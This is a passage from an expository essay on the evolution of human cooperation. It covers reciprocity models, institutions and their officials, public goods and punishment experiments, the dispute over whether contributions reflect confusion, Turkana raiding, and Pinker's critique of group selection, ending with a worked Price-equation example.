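| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

A rough calculation for the first row shows why. In a repeated game with a willing partner, cooperating earns an average of 10, which is 7 more than defecting earns. In a one-shot game, cooperating loses 1. The average gain from cooperating is therefore 0.16 × 7 − 0.84 × 1 = 0.28.

In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a game was one-shot could evolve. With similarly modest benefits, they became so reluctant to believe this that they cooperated in about 60 percent of one-shot games and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones. Agents could therefore become generous by ignoring an accurate belief or by holding an inaccurate one, which could explain why people in an experiment are generous even when they say they believe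 the experimenter's promise that they will never meet their partner.

Delton and colleagues varied the benefit of helping, the length of repeated games, the quality of the clues and the share of one-shot games (10 to 90 percent) across 12,000 runs. They think even 10 percent is far too high for ancestral hunter-gatherers. In half the runs, agents who meant to cooperate accidentally defected 5 percent of the time and used a strategy that never forgave a defection. Generosity still usually evolved. It failed to evolve mainly where games were so short or benefits so small that reciprocity itself could not evolve, which is consistent with the condition w > c/b.

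Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected that the simulations penalized a first refusal too heavily, because agents who defected at the start kept defecting forever. Real people might hold back at first and cooperate later, so a refusal would only delay the relationship. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues accepted that the advantage of generosity might then be smaller, but still expected selection to favor it. They added that a hesitant strategy would not describe the behavior they wanted to explain, generosity at the first meeting. If selection favors generosity in these conditions, that is enough to show that generosity to strangers need not come from group selection. How much of it comes from reciprocity depends on the size of the advantage, which the simulations cannot establish for real ancestral societies.

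### The problem of scale

Cooperation in pairs is not enough to build a road or maintain an army. Suppose that by working, each person gives up 1 unit of benefit and produces 3 units, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of two, workers get back 1.5 units from their own work, which is more than they gave up. In a group of 300, they get back only 0.01 units.

Reciprocity could solve this problem if everyone stopped contributing whenever someone cheated. But withholding help in a large group punishes everyone, not only the cheat as it would in a pair. In a mathematical model published in 1988, Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd found that reciprocity becomes much harder to establish as groups grow. If 90 percent of people are willing to cooperate and groups form at random, the chance of a willing partner in a pair is 90 percent. In a group of ten, the chance that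 all nine others are willing is 39 percent, and in a group of 100 it is about 3 in 100,000. Cooperators could keep contributing despite a few cheats, but then people would do better by cheating.

Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of states, thinks this refutes Pinker's explanation. He writes in *The 'Big Mistake' and 'Grand Deception' Hypotheses* that about three quarters of the people in a hunter-gatherer band are unrelated to any given member, and that average relatedness in a society of hundreds of millions is practically zero. He thinks reciprocity breaks down in groups of more than ten. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the others.

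In a comment on Turchin's post, Tim Tyler argued that most reciprocity takes place between two people, and that a large society can contain any number of such pairs. This works well as an explanation of trade. A baker who deals honestly with 500 customers has 500 separate relationships, none of which depends on the country's population. But as Turchin replied, it does not explain how people drain the meadow.

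Turchin also objects to the idea that leaders trick people into treating their nation as a family. He doubts that anyone could test it, and he notes that elites sometimes give up advantages. For example, powerful men could have more children by having several wives, yet monogamy spread, which he attributes to competition between groups. Tyler instead thinks monogamy spread because most men lose from polygamy and are together stronger than the few who gain. Turchin replied that most societies that adopted monogamy were far from democratic. To support his explanation, Tyler would need evidence that ordinary men in those societies had enough power to impose monogamy.

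### Institutions and their guardians

The most developed reply to the scale objection is that people change the rules until they benefit from cooperating. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, describe an institution as a two-stage process in which people first negotiate rules and then live under them. A group can therefore replace a situation that rewards cheating with one that rewards cooperation.

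This explanation starts from the folk theorem of game theory, according to which almost any level of cooperation can be stable if people interact indefinitely, care enough about the future and know how others have behaved. Many arrangements can be stable, including very bad ones, so people need a way to agree on a good one, such as an assembly. In Spain, farmers who share irrigation canals have met for a thousand years to decide how much water each may take and how to punish those who take more.

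Institutions can also make people care about the future. Between 1200 and 1800, most villages in part of the Italian Alps required a majority vote before anyone could buy or sell rights to the common land. This tied families to the village for generations, and a family that abused the pasture could not easily sell its rights and leave.

Information about who has cheated is harder to obtain as groups grow, but people can pay for it. Merchants in medieval Europe used a system of private courts called the Law Merchant. A merchant could pay to register a complaint about a cheat, and others could pay to check a trader's record before making a deal. The judges could impose fines but had no power to collect them. Traders paid anyway, because an unpaid fine would drive away future partners. The system could therefore run on self-interest, without requiring anyone to punish cheats out of altruism.

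*Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, a 2021 review by the same researchers, argues that small and large societies face the same basic problems of exchange and collective action, but that large ones need many more rules. The Kapauku of New Guinea had about 120 rules, while 40,000 new laws took effect in the United States in 2014 alone. Credit agencies and seller ratings on auction sites spread information about people's reputations, as gossip does in a village, and a tax office can check whether people have contributed to a road.

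Powers and colleagues differ from many supporters of cultural group selection over how people make decisions. If people mostly choose what benefits them, cooperation will last only where the rules reward it. If they mostly copy the majority or high-status people, they may cooperate even when it leaves them worse off in the long run, and competition between groups could then spread such customs. Powers and colleagues conclude that people are largely self-interested when they deal with non-relatives. Competition between groups could still matter, because many sets of rules can be stable. A society might have acquired its good rules through conquest or imitation, even if self-interest maintains them.

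Institutions need honest officials, but Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The social leverage effect* that keeping officials honest can be easier than solving the problem the institution was created for. Villages in rural Japan had trouble preventing overuse of shared forests because no one could watch every villager, so they hired detectives to catch and fine offenders. A detective could take bribes or impose unfair fines, but the villagers had only a few detectives to watch, and a dishonest one stood to lose a valuable reputation.

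In the researchers' mathematical model, long-lived individuals called actors meet strangers who decide whether to trust them. A trusted actor can repay the trust at a cost or cheat. In other rounds, actors can make a smaller payment to an institution that watches for cheats and fines them. They gain nothing from this payment except a better reputation. Actors differ in patience, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a unit of payoff in the next round is worth to them now. Without the institution, and in the most favorable case, an actor will repay trust if

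patience ≥ cost of repaying / (chance that others see it × chance that the next round involves trust × value of being trusted).

In the paper's numerical example, the chance of being seen is 1/4, the chance that the next round involves trust is 1/2, and being trusted is worth 2. Multiplying these gives a denominator of 1/4. If repaying costs 0.1, actors repay if their patience is at least 0.4. If it costs 0.3, they would need a patience of 1.2, which is impossible, so everyone cheats. But paying the institution costs a third as much and is three times as likely to be seen, so it requires about a ninth as much patience, or 0.13, if fines are small. Many people who would cheat a stranger will therefore still support the institution, and its fines and monitoring can make honesty worthwhile.

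The effect depends on how efficiently the institution turns contributions into incentives. When each unit of contributions produced three units of incentives, some cooperation survived in patient populations at more than three times the difficulty at which reputation alone failed. When each unit produced only a third of a unit, the institution made little difference. Where people were patient and cooperation was easy, contributing to the institution left them slightly worse off.

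Lie-Panis and colleagues also cite real cases in which reputation seems to reward people who maintain institutions. Among the Tsimane of the Amazon, men who settle more conflicts are more popular as partners. Across 23 societies, institutions work better where people are more honest when no one is checking. That correlation fits the model, but good institutions could also make people more honest. The model leaves out the serious danger that someone will use the institution's rewards and punishments for private gain.

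Two newer papers model this danger. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025), an online marketplace publishes sellers' reputations but can distort them, and sellers become more or less trustworthy in response. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale may have a reason to make bad sellers look good. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies groups of AI agents whose leaders punish free riders but can accept private payments from those free riders. Making leaders' conduct more visible, the obvious remedy, may be counterproductive under some conditions.

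People may also decide whether to believe an institution. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models people who can rely on their own judgment of others or on an institution's public scores. Trust in the scores can spread from person to person, depending on the institution's size and how much bad behavior it tolerates.

This requires only that someone can easily observe the officials and that the officials have something to lose, so there is no need for an endless series of guardians watching other guardians. The incentive explanation thus predicts that large-scale cooperation will fail where officials can hide what they do or where a bad reputation does them little harm. Widespread corruption in such places fits this prediction, but it is a problem for the view that people have evolved to serve their society.

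### Incentives and transitions

Powers and colleagues attribute cooperation in large societies to self-interest, yet they also believe that human societies "largely meet the criteria" for a major transition. They point out that language lets people coordinate and specialize, as the cells of a body do. Self-interest is compatible with a transition because cells also serve their own genetic interests by cooperating, so showing that people benefit from cooperating can't by itself rule one out.

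The incentive explanation weakens one reason for suspecting a transition. Nejad Kourki observes that thinkers from Plato and Hobbes to Durkheim compared society with an organism, and that this comparison encourages the intuition that the theory of transitions should explain any whole whose parts divide labor. But if prices and courts give a miller and a baker enough reason to specialize, their division of labor is no longer evidence that they are becoming parts of a larger individual.

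To rule out a transition, the skeptic needs the further premise that a group becomes an evolutionary individual only when helping it reproduce is the main way its members can leave descendants, and that human institutions do not put people in this position. Traders at a medieval fair shared an interest in honest dealing as long as cheats lost business, but a merchant could still gain by cheating in secret, and could move to another city or use the profits to raise a larger family. A worker bee or a skin cell has almost no comparable way to gain at the expense of its colony or body.

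Waring and Wood could reject the first part of this premise as it applies to genes, because they think culture is becoming the more important form of inheritance. They would then have to show that societies reproduce culturally and that people's own cultural influence depends on that reproduction. Finding out whether people depend on their societies in this way, genetically or culturally, requires evidence about how families and societies reproduce, not about why travelers tip waiters or merchants pay fines.

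## What experiments and warfare show about human self-sacrifice

Kinship, repeated dealings and reputation can explain why people help when they or their family eventually benefit. Supporters of group selection point to sacrifices that seem to bring no such benefit, such as strangers giving up money for each other in laboratory games and people giving up their lives in war.

Pinker draws a different prediction from each side of the disagreement. If natural selection shaped people to benefit their group at their own expense, they should sacrifice themselves spontaneously and without pay, just as they love their children or enjoy sweet food. If it shaped them to benefit themselves and their kin while living in groups, they should accept a guaranteed loss only when others enslave, conscript, pay or manipulate them.

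### The public goods game

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the public goods game. In a common version, four players receive 20 units of money each and privately decide how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, no matter who contributed. Each unit in the pot therefore grows to 1.6 units, but the person who contributed it gets back only 0.4. A player earns

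20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions.

The table shows what one player earns in the extreme cases.

| | The other three give 20 each | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The player gives 20 | 32 | 8 |
| The player gives nothing | 44 | 20 |

A player who gives everything earns 12 units less in both columns than one who gives nothing, so someone who wants only money should give nothing, whatever the others do. If all four players reason this way, they earn 20 units each, although they could have earned 32.

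Most people don't play like this. Price (2008) reports in *The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation* that players typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money in the first rounds. Contributions usually shrink in later rounds, which Pinker considers evidence against an instinct to serve the group. Supporters of group selection focus more on games in which players can punish each other.

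### Paying to punish strangers

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment of this kind. Their 240 students played in groups of four with the sums described above, for six rounds with punishment and six without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce someone's earnings by 3 units for each unit they spent. Players were anonymous, and the experimenters changed the groups after every round so that no two people met twice.

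Suppose three players give 20 units each and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider earns 44 units and the others earn 24 each. If the three spend 5 units between them on punishment, the free rider loses 15 units, which is more than the 12 gained by not contributing. A player who expects this punishment therefore does better by contributing. But the punishers will never play with this person again, so any improvement benefits other people, and someone who wanted only money would never pay to punish.

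Many players paid to punish free riders anyway. Cooperation flourished in the rounds with punishment and broke down in the rounds without it. Fehr and Gächter called the behavior altruistic punishment and concluded that anger at free riders motivated it. Such punishment creates a second puzzle, because contributors benefit as a group when someone punishes free riders, but each would rather let someone else pay for it.

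### Strong reciprocity

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis think such experiments reveal something basic about human nature. They and their colleagues use the term strong reciprocity for a person's tendency to cooperate, and to punish others who violate norms of cooperation, even at a loss that the person is unlikely to recover. Price finds the name confusing, since strong reciprocators expect nothing in return.

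Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Rejecting an offer of £2 out of £10 costs the second player £2 and punishes the first player, who loses £8. Anthropologists ran this game in 15 small-scale societies, and players did not consistently offer as little as possible in any of them. According to Price, average offers ranged from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia. Two differences between the societies explained 47 percent of the variation in average offers: how much people took part in markets, and how much they depended on cooperating with non-relatives to make a living.

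High offers are weak evidence of generosity, because a selfish player may make them for fear of rejection. If two players are splitting £10, and half of all people reject an offer of £2 but everyone accepts £5, then offering £2 earns the proposer £4 on average, while offering £5 earns £5. Rejections are better evidence of self-sacrifice, since a player who rejects an offer in a single game loses money and gets none back. The differences between societies suggest that people learn how to behave from local life. A tendency to learn what works among one's neighbors could have evolved because it benefited the learner.

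In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), Bowles and Gintis set out how such a costly tendency could have evolved. *Two Book Reviews of A Cooperative Species* (Efferson, 2012) explains that they believe ancestral groups were too large, too changeable and too unrelated for kinship and reciprocity to sustain cooperation. Like David Sloan Wilson, they think that competition between groups favored altruists, while punishment and food sharing reduced altruists' disadvantage within groups. They add violent swings in climate as a source of competition. In their account, people also evolved to internalize norms, so they came to value fairness for itself as well as for the trouble it saves them.

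The last idea matters for Pinker's two predictions because Bowles and Gintis would see a person who evolved to absorb the group's norms as acting spontaneously, while Pinker would see the same person as manipulated.

Efferson admires how Bowles and Gintis test their models against archaeology, genetics and records of past climates. He thinks critics have the most room to disagree about what life was like when human social behavior evolved, because the evidence is so incomplete. Price says that supporters of strong reciprocity do not always make clear whether they mean genetic or cultural selection between groups. Their own model assumes enough migration to seriously weaken genetic selection between groups.

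### Altruism or confusion

All of this assumes that players understand the game. The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West tested that assumption in an experiment published in 2013. According to the news site Live Science, 236 people took part. In one version, players could put coins into a "black box" that paid them an uncertain return. Other people were connected to the box and profited from the coins, exactly as in a public goods game. The players didn't know this, so they could not have been trying to help anyone.

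Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, summarize results showing that people who didn't know they were playing with others contributed about as much as people who did. In both groups, average contributions began at 40 to 50 percent and fell to about 15 percent by the final round, when most players gave nothing and about 4 percent still gave everything. Different processes can produce the same pattern, so the match doesn't prove that the players who knew about the others were confused, but it does mean that the pattern alone is not evidence of altruism.

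A second method is to have people knowingly play with computers, which have no use for money. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that players fell into the same types that economists had described in games between people, with some matching their partners' contributions and others giving nothing. Fair-mindedness, which economists had seen in the matching, cannot explain it here because nobody can treat a computer unfairly. People who misunderstood how to maximize their income also tended to cooperate more.

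The largest of these experiments used the four-player game with 20 units and a multiplier of 1.6. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) recruited 616 people in Lausanne, mostly students. They first had everyone play one round with computers that chose at random, and told them that their decision would have no financial effect on other participants. Even so, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 8.2 units, or 41 percent of the 20 units. In the first round with real people, the average was only a little higher, at about 47 percent.

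The players then spent nine rounds in groups of four. After each round, some saw only their own earnings, some saw only what their group had contributed, and some saw both. Players who saw both cut their contributions faster than those who saw only the contributions, by an extra 1.5 percentage points per round. Seeing the earnings as well should have made no difference to players who understood the rules, because they could have worked out their earnings from the contributions. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only contributions. If disappointment with selfish partners were the main cause of the decline, information about partners should have mattered more than information about money.

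At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to maximize earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25 percent correctly answered no, since each unit contributed returns 0.4 regardless of what the others do. When asked about their motives, 54 percent of those surveyed said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and another 6 percent had wanted to make more than others. But 28 percent chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12 percent chose helping the group even at their own expense. Those are large minorities, though some of these people may have chosen the answer that sounded better.

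The stakes were also small. A unit was worth 0.025 Swiss francs, so the average contribution to the computers wasted about 0.12 francs. People may not think hard about such sums, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin note that larger stakes have generally made little difference in other studies.

Experimenters can also change the rules so that each unit a player contributes returns more than one unit to that player. Selfish and generous players should then both give everything. Burton-Chellew and West point out that many people still hold money back at first and only gradually learn to contribute more. Concern for others cannot easily explain this mistake, since holding back harms everyone.

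Learning could also explain why contributions decline more slowly in games with larger groups or a higher return on each unit. Mistakes cost players fewer coins in these games, so people take longer to notice them. The same pattern appears with the black box, so it need not mean that people stay generous longer when giving costs them less. When each unit returned 0.8 instead of 0.4, players were still putting in about half their coins after 16 rounds. In a 40-round version with computer partners, contributions ended at 6.2 coins out of 20.

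### The dispute over confusion

Many economists reject this explanation. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, replied that experiments, comparisons of cultures and brain studies all support the view that people help deliberately. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared a standard game with one that gave players little information and concluded that simple learning could not produce the whole pattern. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, researchers told some players which choices would maximize their own income and which would maximize the group's. This had no significant effect on contributions, which is hard to explain if most people contribute because they don't know which choices earn them the most.

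Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained their players more thoroughly. Players had to answer a series of questions correctly before they could begin, and afterwards only 2.5 to 4 percent failed a test of whether they knew how to maximize their earnings. They gave significantly more to people than to computers. They still gave something to computers, which Wang and colleagues attributed mainly to social norms.

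Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, noticed that 74 percent of the trained players in one of the two experiments had answered the older test question wrongly. The new question told players that the others had given 30 units in total and asked how much to contribute to earn the most. The older one asked whether that amount depends on what the others give. A player might answer the new question correctly but still cooperate out of self-interest in the real game, mistakenly thinking that a generous contribution could encourage the others to give more in the same round.

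Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, so nobody could tell how much the extra questions had helped. They also cited an earlier finding that people give less to computers when the instructions call contributions "donations" instead of "investments". The usual wording may therefore suggest to players that contributing is profitable. Wang, Li and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that experimenters should minimize confusion, not use it to explain cooperation.

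The most useful measurement in this dispute is the difference between what people give to humans and what they give to computers. Giving to computers shows how much people give even when no one benefits. If people who understand the game give more to humans, the extra amount probably has a social motive. Wang and colleagues found such a difference, so confusion doesn't explain all giving, but the raw contributions that economists once reported as altruism greatly overstated it.

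Even the social part may not come from calculating what is good for the group. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) tested a game with a single decision and doubled the return on each unit from 0.4 to 0.8. This reduced the net cost of giving a unit from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubled the benefit to others. People who weighed the two should have given more, but average contributions differed by less than one percentage point. A habit of giving around half would fit this result better than a desire to do as much good as possible.

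### What people punish

Confusion is a less convincing explanation of punishment than of contributions. A player might wrongly believe that contributing will earn them money, but it is harder to see how anyone could expect to profit by paying to reduce a stranger's earnings after the game is over. Skeptics therefore dispute the purpose of punishment.

In 2012 Max Krasnow and colleagues tested two theories of why people punish cheats. If punishment evolved to uphold group norms, people should punish known cheats even when the cheats threaten only others. If it evolved to get better treatment for the punisher, people should concentrate on cheats they have to deal with themselves. The participants behaved as the second theory predicts. They used a partner's bad reputation to protect themselves and seldom tried to reform cheats who threatened only others. They also cooperated more with cheats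 they had punished than with those they had not, as though the punishment had been part of a negotiation.

This result counts against the idea that people act to enforce their group's rules. On its own, it doesn't explain Fehr and Gächter's punishers, who would not interact again with the people they fined. Skeptics need to add that anger evolved for continuing relationships and still arises between people who won't meet again.

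Strong reciprocity also implies that those who punish should be those who cooperate. The review *Punishment* cites a one-shot public goods game in which free riders punished just as much as cooperators did. Someone who breaks a norm and then pays to hurt others is probably not defending that norm, so fines in the laboratory may come from several motives, including spite and a wish to get ahead of the other players.

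Pinker adds that punishing someone outside the laboratory often requires little sacrifice and can even be profitable. Angry neighbors can damage a cheat's property without giving up much and earn gratitude for it, and police officers and judges receive salaries. This makes real punishment easier to explain, but paying for it can cause trouble. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports an experiment with 950 people. One player received $20 and could keep it all or share it equally with another. A third player could take away $5 or $10 whatever the first player had done. In some groups the first player knew that the third would receive a bonus for punishing. The researchers conclude that such bonuses undermine cooperation. If a punisher profits from every fine, sharing fairly does not protect a player from being fined. Paid punishment therefore works only if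 something deters punishers from abusing their role, such as the reputations that officials stand to lose.

### Gintis's reply to Pinker

Pinker argues that reciprocity and reputation explain most behavior in these games, and he attributes the remaining generosity to intuitions that evolved when people could never be sure of staying anonymous.

In an essay on ProSocial World, Gintis replied that the experiments rule out these selfish motives, because anonymous players cannot improve their reputations and players in a single round cannot expect a later reward. He accepted the logic of the model by Delton and colleagues, in which uncertainty about future meetings makes generosity advantageous, and thought it obvious. But the model shows only that uncertainty could produce generosity. To show that it did, researchers would have to find out whether the people in these experiments were uncertain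 enough, and had enough to lose, for giving to be worthwhile.

Skeptics answer that a promise of anonymity changes players' incentives but not the feelings that evolved under other incentives, just as people cry at films they know to be fiction. Price likewise argues that laboratory games in general are so unlike the situations in which human cooperation evolved that behavior which loses money in the games may well have been advantageous in those situations. On this view, Gintis is right that players aren't secretly hoping for a reward, but their sincerity is little evidence of why their feelings evolved. Biologists similarly distinguish the hunger that makes people eat from the reason hunger evolved, which is that those who ate left more offspring.

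Efferson calls this the "big mistake" hypothesis and raises several difficulties for it. Its supporters often cite experiments in which people gave more money when a picture of eyes appeared on the screen, as if someone were watching. But feeling watched could increase generosity without causing all of it, and the eyes had no reliable effect outside the simplest giving games. People also behave differently in anonymous single encounters than in repeated ones, so they notice the difference. Price agrees that people give less when they have no chance of a return, though they don't stop giving.

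Efferson also complains that nobody has worked out how large the mistake would have to be, or why humans make it and chimpanzees don't. Skeptics often defend the mistake explanation mainly because the alternative is selection between groups, which most biologists consider unlikely. That is a reason to examine the skeptical explanation first, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true. People's partial adjustment fits a mind that responds to clues about future meetings but never becomes certain, and it also fits a mind with both selfish and moral motives, as Gintis believes.

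Gintis also disputes Pinker's description of the problem. He says people who deal honestly or join a protest against a despot are following their moral principles, and usually have no thought of sacrificing themselves for a group. This account is plausible, but it weakens the comparison between people and bees, because a person with principles may defy the group, or help an outsider at its expense.

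### The Turkana raids

Warriors risk their lives, while players in laboratory games risk only small sums, but risking death is not always a sacrifice in the biological sense. Pinker imagines a man who joins a raid with a one-in-ten chance of being killed and a one-in-two chance of abducting extra wives. Suppose he would have four more children if he stayed home, and the extra wives would bear him two on top of those. By joining he can expect 0.9 × (4 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.5 children, so selection could favor the gamble even if he cared nothing for his group.

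The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa, fight without a central government to organize them. In 2011 the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd published a study of 88 recent Turkana raids on other peoples. A raiding party typically contained several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. The warriors faced a substantial risk of death. Some deserted or hung back, and their communities punished them with fines and collective beatings. Mathew and Boyd also found that the rules of war favored the Turkana as a whole, about half a million people, over the smaller groups within the population.

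Both sides cite this study. Pinker emphasizes that men avoid danger unless threatened with shaming or beating, whereas bees sting intruders without such threats. Mathew and Boyd emphasize that hundreds of near-strangers fight together and that their communities punish cowards without a state forcing them to. The two conclusions are compatible, because punishment can make fighting the better choice for each warrior. This still leaves open why people bother to punish.

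Each person who joins a large group in beating someone gives up little and may gain respect, so individual incentives answer part of the question. It is less clear why the rules benefit half a million people when a warrior's neighbors could do better with rules that favored their own settlement. Supporters of cultural group selection attribute this to competition between peoples with different norms. Skeptics need another explanation, such as bargaining among local groups that all wanted protection from the same enemies.

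### Conscripts and comrades

Pinker finds little voluntary martyrdom in the rest of military history. In societies without states, he writes, open battles are noisy but kill few people, and most killing happens in ambushes that are fairly safe for the attackers. The first states relied on slavery and terror. Until the 16th century, European rulers filled their armies with mercenaries, pardoned criminals and thugs, while many Islamic states used enslaved soldiers. National armies became possible when governments could impose conscription and harsh discipline.

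Many men volunteered eagerly for the First World War, an apparent counterexample, but Pinker replies that most of them expected a quick victory and a low risk of death. When the war proved long and deadly, armies kept them fighting by executing deserters and posting soldiers behind the lines with orders to shoot anyone who failed to advance.

Some soldiers throw themselves on grenades to save others. Pinker thinks they act out of loyalty to a small circle of comrades, and he quotes the writer William Manchester, a Marine in the Second World War, who wrote that soldiers "fight for one another." According to the research Pinker cites, recruiters usually find suicide attackers among men with poor prospects of having children, then persuade them with peer pressure, promises of paradise, and money or honor for their families.

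The biologist E. O. Wilson (not David Sloan Wilson) argued that groups of altruists beat groups of selfish individuals. Pinker thinks history instead supports the rule that organized groups beat disorganized ones, and that powerful people usually do the organizing by rewarding and threatening everyone else.

This is good evidence that states could not rely on volunteers alone, but weaker evidence that people have no inclination to sacrifice themselves, because an army may need to coerce the reluctant even if others would fight willingly. Pinker also chose his examples to illustrate an argument, whereas Mathew and Boyd drew a representative sample of raids, including those in which nobody deserted.

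Pinker makes his two predictions harder to test by counting psychological manipulation as a form of coercion. If a soldier dies for his country after years of patriotic education, Pinker can say that others manipulated him, while Bowles and Gintis can say that he had internalized a norm, as people evolved to do. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether people who absorb such norms easily have usually been better or worse off than people who resist them.

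Threats within a group don't settle whether human societies are undergoing a major evolutionary transition, since honeybee workers also police each other. Unlike a honeybee worker, though, a conscript who survives the war can go home and raise a family.

### Evidence about offspring

Experiments are best at separating motives. Researchers can replace people with computers or hide earnings to find out whether players are responding to other people, responding to money, or have misunderstood the rules. But losing a few coins in a laboratory has no measurable effect on how many children someone has, so even a clear experiment cannot determine whether generosity reduced reproductive success while it was evolving.

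Studies of warfare come closer than experiments to measuring self-sacrifice, because death and marriage directly affect reproduction. For a people like the Turkana, researchers could compare how many surviving children were left by regular raiders and by men who avoided raids. They would need to include men who died young and account for the effects of beatings, fines and captured cattle. If raiders left at least as many descendants, their courage would not be a reproductive sacrifice, and explaining it would not require selection between groups. If they left fewer, researchers would also have to count the benefits to the raiders' relatives, and then find out whether communities with more willing fighters had grown at the expense of others.

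## Whether group selection is a mechanism or a metaphor

If researchers found that Turkana communities with more willing fighters had grown at the expense of others, supporters of group selection would say that natural selection had acted on the communities. Pinker would call it history, because historians have always known that some groups conquer or outgrow their neighbors, and he doubts that the language of natural selection adds anything to that.

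### Pinker's dilemma

He complains in part that people use "group selection" for too many things, including any war between groups and any trait that a group's members share. He borrows an example from the biologist George Williams, who pointed out that a fleet herd of deer is only a herd of fleet deer. Each deer is fast because speed helps that deer escape, so the herd's speed needs no further explanation.

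Pinker thinks natural selection is a great idea because it explains why living things look designed although nobody designed them. Genes copy themselves, sometimes with random errors, and the errors that lead to more copies accumulate over many generations. If mutations appeared whenever an organism needed them, the mutations would explain the design, and selection would explain little. If selection happened only once, it would be ordinary cause and effect. For example, we don't need a theory of "edifice selection" to understand why a city's old buildings are more often stone than wood.

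Anyone who appeals to group selection is trying to explain either what societies are like or what people are like, and Pinker thinks the appeal fails in both cases.

For societies, he finds three components of natural selection missing:

- Success does not mean more copies. People call monotheistic religions successful because they have many followers and much wealth and territory. Nobody claims that they split into new religions more often than others and so make up a growing share of the world's thousands of religions.
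- Variation is not blind. Leaders and reformers invent laws and tactics on purpose, often to defeat a rival, whereas mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs.
- There is no chain of descendants. The Roman Empire itself took over most of the ancient world. It did not breed small empires that resembled it except for a few random changes and whose own offspring came to outnumber all other empires.

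Pinker accepts that natural selection can act on things other than genes, such as computer programs that copy and mutate code. He says it could also apply to groups that budded off new groups, passed on their traits faithfully apart from blind errors, and competed with other such groups. But he has never seen a proposed case that meets these conditions.

When group selection is used to explain human psychology, genes are what gets copied, with blind errors, but the theory then predicts sacrifices that selection would remove. Pinker's example is a gene that drives its carriers to launch suicide attacks, which win wars for their group. Everyone who survives benefits from the victory, but the survivors are mostly people without the gene, so it dies out even in a victorious group, leaving aside any benefit to the attackers' relatives. He thinks a tendency to persuade other people to make the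 attack could spread instead. He allows one exception, a population whose groups bud off new groups faster than their members have babies, which he considers possible in theory but unlikely in practice.

A suicide attack is an extreme case. Whether selection removes a tendency to make smaller sacrifices depends on how much the altruist loses, how much the group gains, and how unevenly altruists are spread among groups.

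### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, one group of 100 people has 80 altruists and another has 20. Each person's fitness, or number of offspring, is 1 plus the share of altruists in the group, minus 0.1 if the person is an altruist. Each altruist thus adds 0.01 to the fitness of each of the 100 members, for a total benefit of 1, and loses 0.1. Offspring are altruists if and only if their parent is.

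| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per altruist | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.58 |
| Offspring per selfish person | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Size of the next generation | 172 | 118 | 290 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 136 (79.1%) | 22 (18.6%) | 158 (54.5%) |

Altruists lose ground within each group but gain ground overall, because most of them live in the group that grows faster.

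In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price (not Michael Price, the critic of strong reciprocity) found a general way to split such a change into two parts:

average fitness × change in the share of altruists = selection between groups + selection within groups.

The part between groups measures whether groups with more altruists are also fitter. Members of the first group leave 1.72 offspring on average, which is 0.27 above the population's average of 1.45, and the group's share of altruists is 0.3 above the average of 0.5. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.081. The second group is below both averages by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.081. The mean of the two products, called the covariance, is therefore 0.081.

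For the part within groups, multiply each group's average fitness by the change in its own share of altruists. This gives 1.72 × −0.0093 for the first group and 1.18 × −0.0136 for the second, both of which come to −0.016. The whole change is therefore

1.45 × change = 0.081 − 0.016 = 0.065,

so the share of altruists rises by 0.065/1.45, or about 4.5 percentage points.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer without any mention of selection between groups. Relatedness measures how much likelier altruists are than other people to have altruists around them. Of the 100 altruists, 80 live in the group that is 80 percent altruistic and 20 in the group that is 20 percent altruistic, so the average altruist's group is 68 percent altruistic. For the average selfish person, the figure is 32 percent. The difference is 0.36, and

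rB − C = 0.36 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.26.

This value is positive, so altruism spreads. It equals the difference between altruists and selfish people in the last column of the table, 1.58 − 1.32 = 0.26. Multiplying it by 0.25, the variance of the trait in the whole population, gives the 0.065 from Price's equation.

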